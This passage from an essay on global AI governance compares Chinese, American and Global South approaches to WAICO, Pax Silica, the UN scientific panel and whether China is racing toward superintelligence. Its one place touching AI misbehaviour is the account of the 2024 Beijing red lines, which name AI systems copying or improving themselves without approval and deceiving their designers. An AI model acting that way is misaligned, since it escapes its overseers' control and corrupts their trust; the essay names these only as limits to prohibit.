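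In October 2018, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China should take the lead in AI theory and win the advantage in its key technologies. He called AI an important means of gaining the initiative in global technological competition. When the Politburo returned to the subject in April 2025, he told it to face up to the gaps in China's basic theory and core technology and to concentrate on advanced chips and software. By then, broad American chip controls had been in place for two and a half years.

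| Text | Main audience | What China wants | How other countries appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 development plan | Chinese officials and companies | World-leading AI by 2030 | Competitors, and partners in research |
| Xi to the Politburo, 2018 | The Communist Party | The initiative in technological competition | Mainly competitors |
| 2023 Initiative | Foreign governments | Equal rights to AI | Equals |
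| Xi to the Politburo, 2025 | The Communist Party | Self-reliance in chips and software | Leaders to catch up with, and poorer countries to help |
| Xi in Shanghai, 2026 | Foreign leaders and companies | "a symphony of international cooperation" | Partners |

The tone varies considerably with the audience, but Beijing has stated both messages openly. The 2017 plan was public and also contains a passage on taking part in global governance. In his April 2025 speech, Xi called for both self-reliance and help to the Global South. He wanted China to hold the initiative in both AI development and governance, so he apparently saw no conflict between writing the world's rules and leading in the technology.

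China has used the same phrase for both, which shows how closely the two are connected. Xi told the Politburo that China's AI should develop in a healthy and orderly way, in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Fifteen months later, the foreign ministry used the phrase in its summary to describe WAICO's purpose, with "all humanity" in place of China. Dozens of governments have now signed up to that aim.

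American officials also tell different audiences different things, promising dominance to voters and partnership to buyers. But the White House put "Winning the Race" on the cover of a document that foreign governments were bound to read, whereas Beijing leaves competitive language out of the texts it asks others to sign. Researchers who surveyed only China's English-language diplomatic papers would therefore find hardly any race framing, even though its industrial plans contain a lot.

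### Proposals by Chinese scientists and scholars

Some of China's best-known computer scientists worry about superintelligence far more openly than their government does. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Like his government, he wanted the UN to have a central role, but his reason was the extinction risk. He also suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI and peace.

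In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and deceiving its own designers. The signatories, who included Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, all of Tsinghua University, also wanted governments to keep a register of the largest training runs. In October 2025 Yao and Zhang signed an international statement, organised by the American Future of Life Institute, that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement goes much further than anything in the Initiative or the Action Plan.

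Researchers at the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory have written something closer to a technical transition plan. In *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), Zhou Bowen and colleagues imagine a graph of AI capability against safety, with a 45-degree line along which the two advance together. They think that AI has fallen well below this line because developers put much more effort into capability, and that it should return to the line and stay near it. In 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, followed this with a framework for measuring dangerous abilities. Its "yellow line" marks an early warning, and its "red line" marks a risk that developers should not accept.

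Zhou's plan does not require anyone to stop, unlike the statement that Yao and Zhang signed. Capabilities can speed up if safety research does too. However, the plan's two axes, safety and capability, have no common unit. An engineer can count the tasks a model completes, but nobody knows how to measure whether a system much cleverer than its makers is safe, so nobody could tell exactly where the line was.

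Other scholars give more attention to rivalry. Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua, argued in 2020 that digital technology had become the centre of a contest between two superpowers, the United States and China. Yan offers an analysis rather than a plan, but he describes the world much as many American strategists do. Yao, Zhang and Xue also work at Tsinghua, so country and employer don't explain why their views differ from his.

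### How far scholars can publish independent plans

Chinese scholars can propose detailed policies while the government is still undecided. In 2023 the State Council put an AI law on its legislative agenda. A team led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences soon published a complete model law, under which a new national office would license AI products for uses listed as risky. Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, and other lawyers published a competing draft in 2024. The scholars disagreed publicly about how strictly the state should regulate AI companies.

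Writers in China have less freedom to write about foreign policy and political power. A scholar in Beijing could hardly publish a plan for American inspectors to enter Chinese data centres over the government's objections, and no one there could publish Amodei's argument that the Communist Party must not be the first to control superintelligence. A Chinese group like ControlAI, which recruits members of parliament to press their own government, would generally need an official sponsor before it could register, and it would have no independent parliament to lobby.

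Many of the people who write about AI governance in China also work for or advise the state. Xue Lan chaired the expert committee that wrote national principles for responsible AI in 2019. *全球人工智能治理趋势* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, presents its survey of global governance as observations since the government's Action Plan. These ties to the state do not make the work insincere. American think tanks also write with officials in mind, and some take money from the companies they study, but they are free to disagree with the president.

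This kind of filtering can make published plans differ between countries even when the authors' opinions do not. Suppose that 100 Chinese scholars want to write about AI for foreign readers, and that half favour cooperation and half favour an all-out race. If publishers accept 90 per cent of the first group's proposals and 10 per cent of the second group's, readers see 45 plans for cooperation and 5 for a race, so nine-tenths of the published plans favour cooperation although only half the scholars do.

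The figures are invented, and the real filter also works in the opposite direction, since it would hinder a proposal to give up national control over AI. Foreign organisers also filter views by inviting Chinese scientists who already share their concerns. So in a comparison of countries, the Chinese texts are good evidence of what the government wants others to hear, and the boldest scientists' statements show that some people disagree with its emphasis, but neither can show how common a view is.

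### Whether the cooperative language is a bid for influence

An American official told Reuters in August 2026 that China had designed WAICO "to advance a competing vision for AI". Plenty of evidence supports this. The principle of "equal rights to develop AI" suits China because its rival is withholding chips. Common standards help Chinese companies if the standards follow Chinese practice, because foreign buyers that require a particular format or test will favour suppliers who already meet it. WAICO's role in matching supply with demand also looks a lot like trade promotion.

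The open models that China offers the world also build up a following for its industry. According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama together had about 645 million downloads in 2026. (Automated systems download the same model again and again, so this overstates the number of users, probably for all three.)

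China's defenders can accept all of these points and still argue that other countries benefit. Kenya or Laos can run an open model without paying for it or asking permission, whatever Alibaba's motives for releasing it. At the UN, the United States and China each wanted credit for their own resolution on AI, but each also co-sponsored the other's. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted the American resolution, on safe and trustworthy AI, and then the Chinese one, on capacity building, both without opposition.

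In Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. That is 1,000 a year, or about 27 for each of WAICO's other 37 members if nobody else took any. Lawfare compares such programmes to the scholarships with which the Soviet Union brought students from newly independent countries to a university in Moscow. The Soviet Union wanted influence, but the students still got degrees. Lawfare also points out that the United States has closed its Agency for International Development, which paid for much of American digital aid, so some countries may have no American offer to compare with the Chinese one.

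Since the same offer can serve both purposes, a better test of sincerity is how Beijing acts when cooperation requires it to give something up. Its record on that test is weaker. The 2023 Initiative opposes using monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt AI supply chains, yet China has used its near-monopoly over critical minerals to retaliate in the tariff war with the United States. The government can fairly say that Washington started it, but the Initiative makes no exception for retaliation.

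Open models will be a harder test of China's promise of equal access. In Shanghai, Xi told governments not to overstretch the idea of national security in AI. A few weeks later, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models. There may be good safety reasons for such limits, and American laboratories also keep their best models closed. But if China withdraws its strongest models once they become valuable enough, it will have offered equal access only to the models it could spare.

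China's relationship with the UN is harder to judge. Building a new organisation in Shanghai within days of the first UN dialogue seems inconsistent with putting the UN at the centre, but the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, did not treat it as a rival. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that every nation needed a seat at the table, a position that would have been hard to reconcile with declining the invitation.

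The offer of access is probably sincere, because China gives up little by making it and gains customers and friends. There is much less reason to think Beijing would accept limits on its own development, and WAICO gives no evidence either way because it doesn't ask for such limits. The foreign ministry's mild answer to Amodei's proposal for a pause in December is more relevant, but it didn't commit China to anything.

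### Washington's draft letter

The American government launched its own organisation, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, critical minerals and AI models. The other founders were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories. In June, 35 countries joined a looser "AI Opportunity Statement", which expresses a shared vision with the United States.

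In August, Reuters obtained a draft letter from the State Department to those 35 countries. The version published by The Jerusalem Post says, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Under the draft, members of Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft does not mention China or WAICO, but the American official said that countries "can't have it both ways". China's embassy replied that politicising technology would stifle progress and serve nobody.

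ChinaTechNews reported on 19 August that the letter had not been sent. Al Manassa, an Egyptian news site, reported the same and added that the letter was not a binding decision. No later report appears to show that the State Department sent it, so the draft is evidence of what some American officials wanted, not of settled policy. By early December the United States and nine partners had signed a further declaration on supply chains, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), which also mentions a proposed $250 million fund.

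WAICO's lack of exclusivity makes China look like the more generous host, but it is also good tactics. Most countries already depend on American chips or cloud services, so an organisation that made them choose sides would lose many of them. The United States has more to withhold, so it can try to demand exclusivity. That demand fits the lead-first idea of a coalition that puts countries outside it at a growing disadvantage, except that the draft offered members no part in writing the rules.

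Kazakhstan was the only country Reuters knew to be in both groups. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), it joined Pax Silica in June as the first Central Asian member, bringing large reserves of critical minerals, and signed the WAICO agreement a month later. A letter sent in August would have forced an immediate choice only on Kazakhstan and served mainly to deter other countries. In October, Assel Bitabar wrote in RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* that Kazakhstan still had not chosen between them, because it needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules.

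## Global South proposals: access to AI and a say in its rules

Like Kazakhstan, many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America want both access to AI and a say in its rules. Three texts contain most of their requests. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is the longest. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging powers that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on governing AI. The declaration of India's AI Impact Summit followed in February 2026.

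These proposals respond to a severe shortage of AI resources. According to the African Union, 30 countries had all of the world's supercomputers in 2023, and only about 40 per cent of Africans used the internet. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report that China and the United States hold about 84 per cent of AI patents. They also cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost a billion dollars by 2027. Countries that cannot afford this have to use models designed abroad for other places, often with little data in their own languages.

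### What the African Union asks, and of whom

The Executive Council of the 55-member African Union adopted the strategy in Accra in July 2024. It isn't binding, as Okolo and Raji point out, and most of its requests are addressed to Africans. Under the strategy, governments should declare AI a national priority, train specialists and persuade them to stay, while companies should invest and help build African datasets. The last request is for foreign donors to support data, compute and skills.

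The African Union wants most of the money for its AI programme to come from African governments and companies, so that the continent has "sovereign AI capabilities". It proposes two conferences on financing by 2030 and a regional fund that would also take foreign and charitable money, but it doesn't say how much the whole programme would cost.

The strategy's economic hopes are modest. It cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.2 to 4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, and calculates that Africa would gain $110 to 220 billion if it captured 5 per cent. Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people, so even that would be little more than a quarter of an equal share per person.

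African officials miss many AI meetings because the meetings take place in rich countries and travel is expensive, or because nobody told them about the event. Few of them have technical advisers. The African Union's strategy for gaining a say in AI rules is therefore to train diplomats, agree on common positions before major conferences and bid to host some of them. Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, sees a wider change in the organisation's stance, from taking part in processes run by others to insisting on a say while the rules are still in draft.

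Emigration makes it harder to tell which country a proposal comes from. According to the strategy, experts from Africa are often at the centre of international discussions, but as part of a brain drain. Raji is a Nigerian lawyer studying in Illinois, and Okolo runs a research organisation in Washington, so a count by country of affiliation would list their argument for African access to AI as American.

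### The BRICS statement and the New Delhi declaration

The BRICS leaders make a broader claim, that every country has a right to develop AI as well as to use it. They ask for access to AI technology and its "critical components", which presumably include chips, and for an end to barriers in supply chains, but they don't mention the United States or its export controls. They also want development banks to help poorer countries pay for infrastructure, developers to publish open models, and the United Nations to be at the centre of rule-making. All of this applies only to civilian AI.

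Trivium China's *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (2025) likens the statement to Beijing's initiative, and the passages on sovereignty and equal rights are closely similar. But Brazil hosted the summit, and some of the text, such as the call for fair payment when developers use copyrighted work, has little to do with Chinese diplomacy. Developing countries also had their own reasons to want a right to AI, whoever first proposed the wording.

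The New Delhi declaration has much wider support but much more modest demands. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), 88 countries and organisations adopted it, including the United States and China. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages. Its signatories "take note" of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful applications and a set of principles for retraining workers, but they do not promise to supply anything.

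| What the text asks for | African Union | BRICS | AI Impact Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Shared computing and data centres in Africa | Access to technology and components | Affordable access, under a voluntary charter |
| Finance | Mainly African money, with foreign help | Fewer barriers, and help from development banks | No request |
| Skills | Training from primary school to government | International cooperation on training | Voluntary principles on retraining |
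| Data | Open government data and African-language datasets | Fair access for developing countries | No request |
| Open technology | Open science platforms | Open models | Open-source applications "where appropriate" |
| A say in the rules | African positions, diplomats and conferences | Decisions through the UN | General cooperation, with no new votes or seats |

### How India, Brazil and African states differ

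India has more reason than most African states to expect that it can build leading AI. In March 2024, its government approved an AI programme worth more than 100 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion), with computing power as the largest item. The New Delhi summit was also a showcase for investors, and a host that wants American companies to build data centres has little reason to demand that they give up control. Fortune, whose headline announced a "$200 billion boost", found the week stronger on investment than on binding commitments, which disappointed people who had hoped that middle powers would gain more influence over AI.

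Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, is more willing to name an opponent. D'Auria reports in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* that Lula told the BRICS summit AI must not become a privilege or "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires". Lula sees a small group of rich owners as the danger, and public rules and a share for everyone as the remedy. Brazil also has national ambitions. Its 2024 AI plan provides for about 23 billion reais of spending over four years and aims for one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers.

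African plans also use competitive language. The African Union wants the continent to be competitive in the global AI market, and Rwanda wants to be "Africa's AI lab". If several African countries want to be the continent's hub, most of them will fail. But none of these governments needs a rival to fall behind. Rwanda could succeed even if Kenya also did well, whereas Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028 depends on China being at least a year behind. These African ambitions are closer to the European Commission's industrial policy than to a race framing.

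### The UN panel and how states voted

The United Nations is the one place where these governments have enough votes to create something. An advisory body to the secretary-general found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states, mostly from the Global South, belonged to none of seven major initiatives on AI governance, such as those of the G7 group of rich democracies (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). The same body recommended a scientific panel on AI, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

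In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to set up the panel and the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting on AI governance. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. They assess existing research and have no regulatory power. The speaker for the Group of 77 (G77), the developing countries' caucus at the UN, stressed that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but still wanted strong capacity building and real participation, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

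The consensus broke down when the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the United States demanded a recorded vote, called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach", and argued that the UN should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert. The Inquirer reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

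About nine days later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It probably treated the declaration and the panel differently because the declaration commits it to nothing, while the panel can publish conclusions that the US government may dislike.

A second vote, in November 2026, divided states quite differently. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports that Russia proposed a resolution on the UN's role in civilian AI, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The Assembly's committee on economic questions approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though Kommersant reports 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

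| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Where American allies stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing the panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | Mostly for |
| Russia's draft, in committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | Mostly against |

Many of the reasons for the November votes were narrower than the apparent split between North and South. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The European Union thought the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Mexico voted for the text but wanted states to respect the existing mandates of the panel and dialogue.

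Developing countries did not vote as a bloc either. At least 55 of the G77's 134 members did not vote for the draft. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next dialogue. Its objection is perhaps the clearest example of the access framing in the debate.

### Whose researchers work with China

Research links are another sign of where countries are heading. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) studied almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, along with later papers that cited them, to find out which countries' researchers write together and cite each other more than expected.

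Raw counts would be misleading because large countries write many papers with everyone. In 2021, for example, Italian researchers wrote 198 papers with French colleagues and Tunisians wrote only 52. But those 52 were about 15 per cent of Tunisia's international papers, while France's share of Italy's was about 5 per cent. Gallo and colleagues therefore generated random networks in which each country kept roughly its actual number of partners and joint papers, and chance decided who worked with whom. They then calculated a score for each pair:

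*z* = (observed papers − expected papers) ÷ standard deviation in the random networks

If two countries would have 100 joint papers by chance, with a standard deviation of 10, but actually have 130, their score is 3. In the study, an average score above 2 counts as a significant link. Two countries "converge" when their scores for both joint papers and citations rise over the years.

By this measure, the United States and China have moved apart since 2000. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. Brazil, Russia, India and several other countries moved closer to China, and India also moved away from the United States. France, Japan and Canada were among the countries that moved closer to both powers. The study concludes that developing countries and some richer ones are integrating only with China.

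That conclusion is about a trend, and the United States started far ahead. Between 2017 and 2021 it had significant links with 46 countries, while China had them with 17. India still had a significant link with the United States despite the decline. The trends also cover only the 30 countries that publish most, which leaves out most of Africa. The data on AI papers end in 2021, before America's broad chip controls and before WAICO.

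Countries with close research ties don't always vote together. The study's final classification places Australia among the countries converging with China, but Australia opposed the draft resolution that China's partners supported. Scientists choose co-authors for their skills, money and data, while their governments may choose allies for other reasons.

### Whether these are plans for superintelligence

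The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, so it is not a transition plan in the strict sense. The African Union's document is a little closer to one. The Union wants its Commission to lead Africa's part in debates on "existential risks", calls for research into long-term dangers and proposes a yearly conference on AI safety. It also warns that military AI could wrongly predict an attack, prompting one side to arm and the other to respond. But most of the document is about adopting existing AI.

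Only BRICS devotes a paragraph to AGI. Its leaders want a "prudent approach", with ethical research that speeds up growth in developing countries. They fear that if a few actors control AGI, inequality will deepen and other countries will become dependent on those actors. They don't discuss the risk of losing control of AGI itself.

People who fear a loss of control may find the proposed remedy alarming. If each developer of a dangerous system has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing control of it, and accidents are independent, then with 20 developers the chance that at least one of them will lose control in a given year is about 18 per cent. Developers who publish their models openly also cannot take them back when someone discovers a fault. The BRICS leaders point out that open models let outside researchers look for faults. This helps with ordinary software and present-day AI, but could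 come too late for a system that is already dangerous.

Critics can therefore object that these texts neglect the most important risk. A data centre in Lagos will be useless if superintelligence kills everyone, and poorer countries would have had no part in the decision that led to it. Their governments have a strong interest in stopping a reckless project abroad, but they direct their diplomacy at getting a share in the technology.

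Defenders of the access framing can answer that exclusion is itself one of the dangers. If developers keep AGI under control and it can do most paid work, countries that rely on low-cost labour would lose their main advantage, while profits and tax revenue would go to the countries where the AI companies are based. Voters in a country like the United States might secure a share of that wealth for themselves, but people in Malawi would have no vote there. Delaying useful AI also means more deaths in countries with few doctors and unreliable electricity.

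I think both arguments are right about the danger they describe, though they conflict more over technology than over rules. Developing countries could use more votes to support a limit on dangerous AI as easily as to oppose one. A right to develop any AI without barriers would be incompatible with such a limit. The BRICS statement calls for both, so its signatories would eventually have to choose.

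The UN panel may make the choice harder to avoid. Developing countries wanted the panel partly for equal access to knowledge, and some of that knowledge is about extreme risk. The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first Global Dialogue. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, said science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, warned that humanity will not get the benefits it hopes for on the present path.

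Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, thinks the UN's AI panel needs both scientific independence and political support. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance the two. China has already asked the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue", so its members may have to decide how much attention to give each kind of danger.

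Some researchers in the Global South already work on extreme risk. The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains Africans to research AI safety and governance. Its founder, Cecil Abungu, wrote *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) with Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan. They accept that highly capable AI might pursue goals that conflict with human values and cause a global catastrophe, but they disagree with the assumption that only the United States, China and Europe can do much about it. They argue that countries such as India and Singapore could have real influence, partly because of how companies build and use advanced models and partly because Global South coalitions have shaped international rules before.

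This approach could make an agreement on limits easier to reach. A country without big data centres could give up the hope of building the largest models later and ask in return for a share in the benefits of permitted AI and a seat on the body that sets the limit on training. Under MIRI's draft, Washington and Beijing would decide whether to grant that seat, which is the kind of arrangement the G77 has been objecting to.

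## Is China racing to superintelligence?

American plans for staying ahead of China and American plans for a joint halt rest on opposite guesses about Beijing. People who want a lead first expect China to use any American pause to build superintelligence itself. People who want joint limits usually think that China has not entered such a race and that Washington could still keep it out of one. This is partly a question of fact, but the word "race" covers three different claims:

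- China competes with the United States in AI.
- Chinese companies are trying to build AGI.
- The Chinese state is racing for a decisive and lasting advantage over other countries, and expects superintelligence to provide it.

China is clearly competing in AI, and its government has aimed for a world-leading position since 2017. But competition alone does not show that Beijing wants superintelligence, because countries also compete in cars and solar panels without expecting the winner to disarm everyone else.

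### What Chinese companies want

Several Chinese companies are openly trying to build AGI. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Moonshot, another leading developer, has the same goal. Some companies also hope for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's models, told policymakers and investors at a state-backed technology forum in March that she expected "self-evolution" to be AI's main trend in the coming year. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

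These companies may not mean what Americans mean by AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao both argue that true AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. Zilan Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from experience. Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence inside a data centre. Qian suspects that each side imagines the future it is best equipped for, since China has factories and a shortage of chips, and America has the reverse.

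A route to AGI that depends on building robots would be slow, which gives rivals time to respond and makes a decisive advantage less likely. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, thinks they believe in both AGI and self-improvement more than most observers realise. But he also told Thompson that they see themselves as "fast followers", who leave the hard problems of safety and security to the Americans and expect to use the solutions. That is a sensible business strategy, but not in a winner-take-all race.

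### What the Chinese state is planning

The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is China's most comprehensive national plan for AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the initiative mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI through industry, science and public services, partly because China's population is ageing. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed the world without giving any one country permanent control of it.

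The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature approved in March 2026, mentions AGI, but the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* observes that the subject gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. The plan encourages work on agents and robots, then tells officials to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* interprets "explore" as a hedge, since Beijing may doubt that ever-larger models are the only route, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) warns that the Chinese term translated here as "general artificial intelligence" does not necessarily have the same connotations as "AGI", and it can simply mean AI with many uses.

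A government could pursue superintelligence in secret, so how it allocates resources is better evidence than its public plans. A government rushing to build superintelligence would probably put most of the country's best chips into one or two projects. Transformer found no concerted move in China to centralise compute.

The Five-Year Plan provides for a national computing network, mainly to avoid waste. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments published by Stanford University, Kendra Schaefer explains that the network would send work to data centres with idle chips. Paul Triolo notes that the plan also proposes to "explore" very large computing clusters, which a crash programme would need. But Ben Murphy finds that the plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their own technical routes, which a state directing a single project would be unlikely to do.

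Chinese developers also spend far less than American ones. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including the proceeds of its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. That compares only one company with one investor, but the national gap is similar. American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. Amadori and colleagues cite the Bank of China's announcement that it would invest one trillion yuan (about $140 billion), which would be less than the American spending even if the bank spent it all in a single year.

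Low spending doesn't prove low ambition, because a government that wanted to race but couldn't get chips would also spend less. Beijing's eight-month delay in letting in Nvidia's H200 is better evidence of low ambition, because it suggests that protecting Huawei mattered more to Beijing than getting stronger chips quickly. But China's leaders might still have been preparing for a longer contest, in which having a domestic chip industry would justify the delay.

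### Reasons for concern

The same Five-Year Plan also contains more combative language. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan promises "extraordinary measures" to make China a global leader in AI and other technologies. Chorzempa, commenting for DigiChina, highlights the plan's references to winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". He counts 52 mentions of AI, against six in the previous plan, and sees striking similarities to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Both documents treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and aim to speed up its development and use.

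China's armed forces are part of this effort. According to Janes, a publisher of defence intelligence, the plan prioritises the army's move towards "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous systems. Triolo argued in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that China's leading AI developers were civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. American lawmakers disagree, and a November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee has an annex on Zhipu and the army's Cyberspace Force. But military leaders can want drones and better cyberattacks without believing in superintelligence, and the Pentagon wants them too.

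State money also supports the industry. DigiChina lists government purchases of computing services, cheaper compute for small companies and rapidly growing bank lending to technology firms. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that Beijing deliberately promotes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. If so, Beijing's goal is similar to David Sacks's, which is market share. That would also weaken the case that China is seeking a decisive advantage, because a state that expected its best models to bring dominance would be unwise to let its rivals download them.

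Chinese models have become very good. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) puts China about half a year behind the best American systems, but notes that nobody has a reliable way to measure the gap. Chinese companies made five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers. China also installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, and by one estimate it will add almost six times as much electricity generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. If China caught up in chips and models, it might put them to use faster than the United States could.

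American officials and companies attribute part of this progress to distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. These accusations are good evidence that Chinese companies badly want to keep up. They are weaker evidence on whether China could pull ahead, since a developer that depends on copying needs someone else to build the original. If Chinese laboratories rely on American models as heavily as the committee believes, slower American progress would slow them as well, which weakens one argument against an American slowdown.

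The most recent evidence on the leadership's thinking is ambiguous. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" might produce AI whose goals conflict with what people expect of it, which could endanger humanity. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion rather than the leadership's. Even so, it is now harder to argue that Beijing has never thought about superintelligence. Leaders who take the idea seriously might become more willing to accept limits, or more determined to build superintelligence first.

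### Is the race a Western invention?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has made the best-known case that China is not racing to superintelligence. He does not deny that China competes in AI, but he describes the story that it is racing to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a version of the argument that Amadori and colleagues quote, a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and China's plans and spending don't show such an attempt, so the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Many of those who spread the story also benefit from it through investment and lighter regulation.

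The claim that China is racing to superintelligence predates the evidence for it. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to match it. One official later concluded that Altman had been using the claim as a sales pitch.

But the motives of the people who tell a story don't settle whether it is true, and parts of the argument are now weaker. Race talk is harder to describe as almost exclusively Western now that Chinese executives have begun to discuss self-improving AI and Beijing has written of seizing the strategic initiative. Thompson notes that experts who once insisted that China was not pursuing AGI have become less certain. Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim, about a state bid for dominance through superintelligence, has held up better, since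 none of the new evidence shows such a bid.

The best reply is that China's later capability could matter even if it isn't racing today. Suppose Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity until 2028, then sees an American model do a year of research in a week and changes its mind. If Chinese companies are six months behind, Beijing will already have engineers, data centres and models to build on, and could quickly take control of them. Military planners pay more attention to what a rival could do than to what it currently wants because governments can change their intentions much faster than they can build chip factories.

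This is a serious argument for caution, but it supports some policies much more strongly than others. Better security at American laboratories and close attention to Chinese data centres make sense whatever Beijing intends. The case for faster American development is weaker. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a leader's advances often help its followers. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it didn't disclose its methods, but the release showed that models could gain a lot from reasoning at length before answering. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. If China is following America towards superintelligence, faster American development may mostly mean that both arrive sooner.

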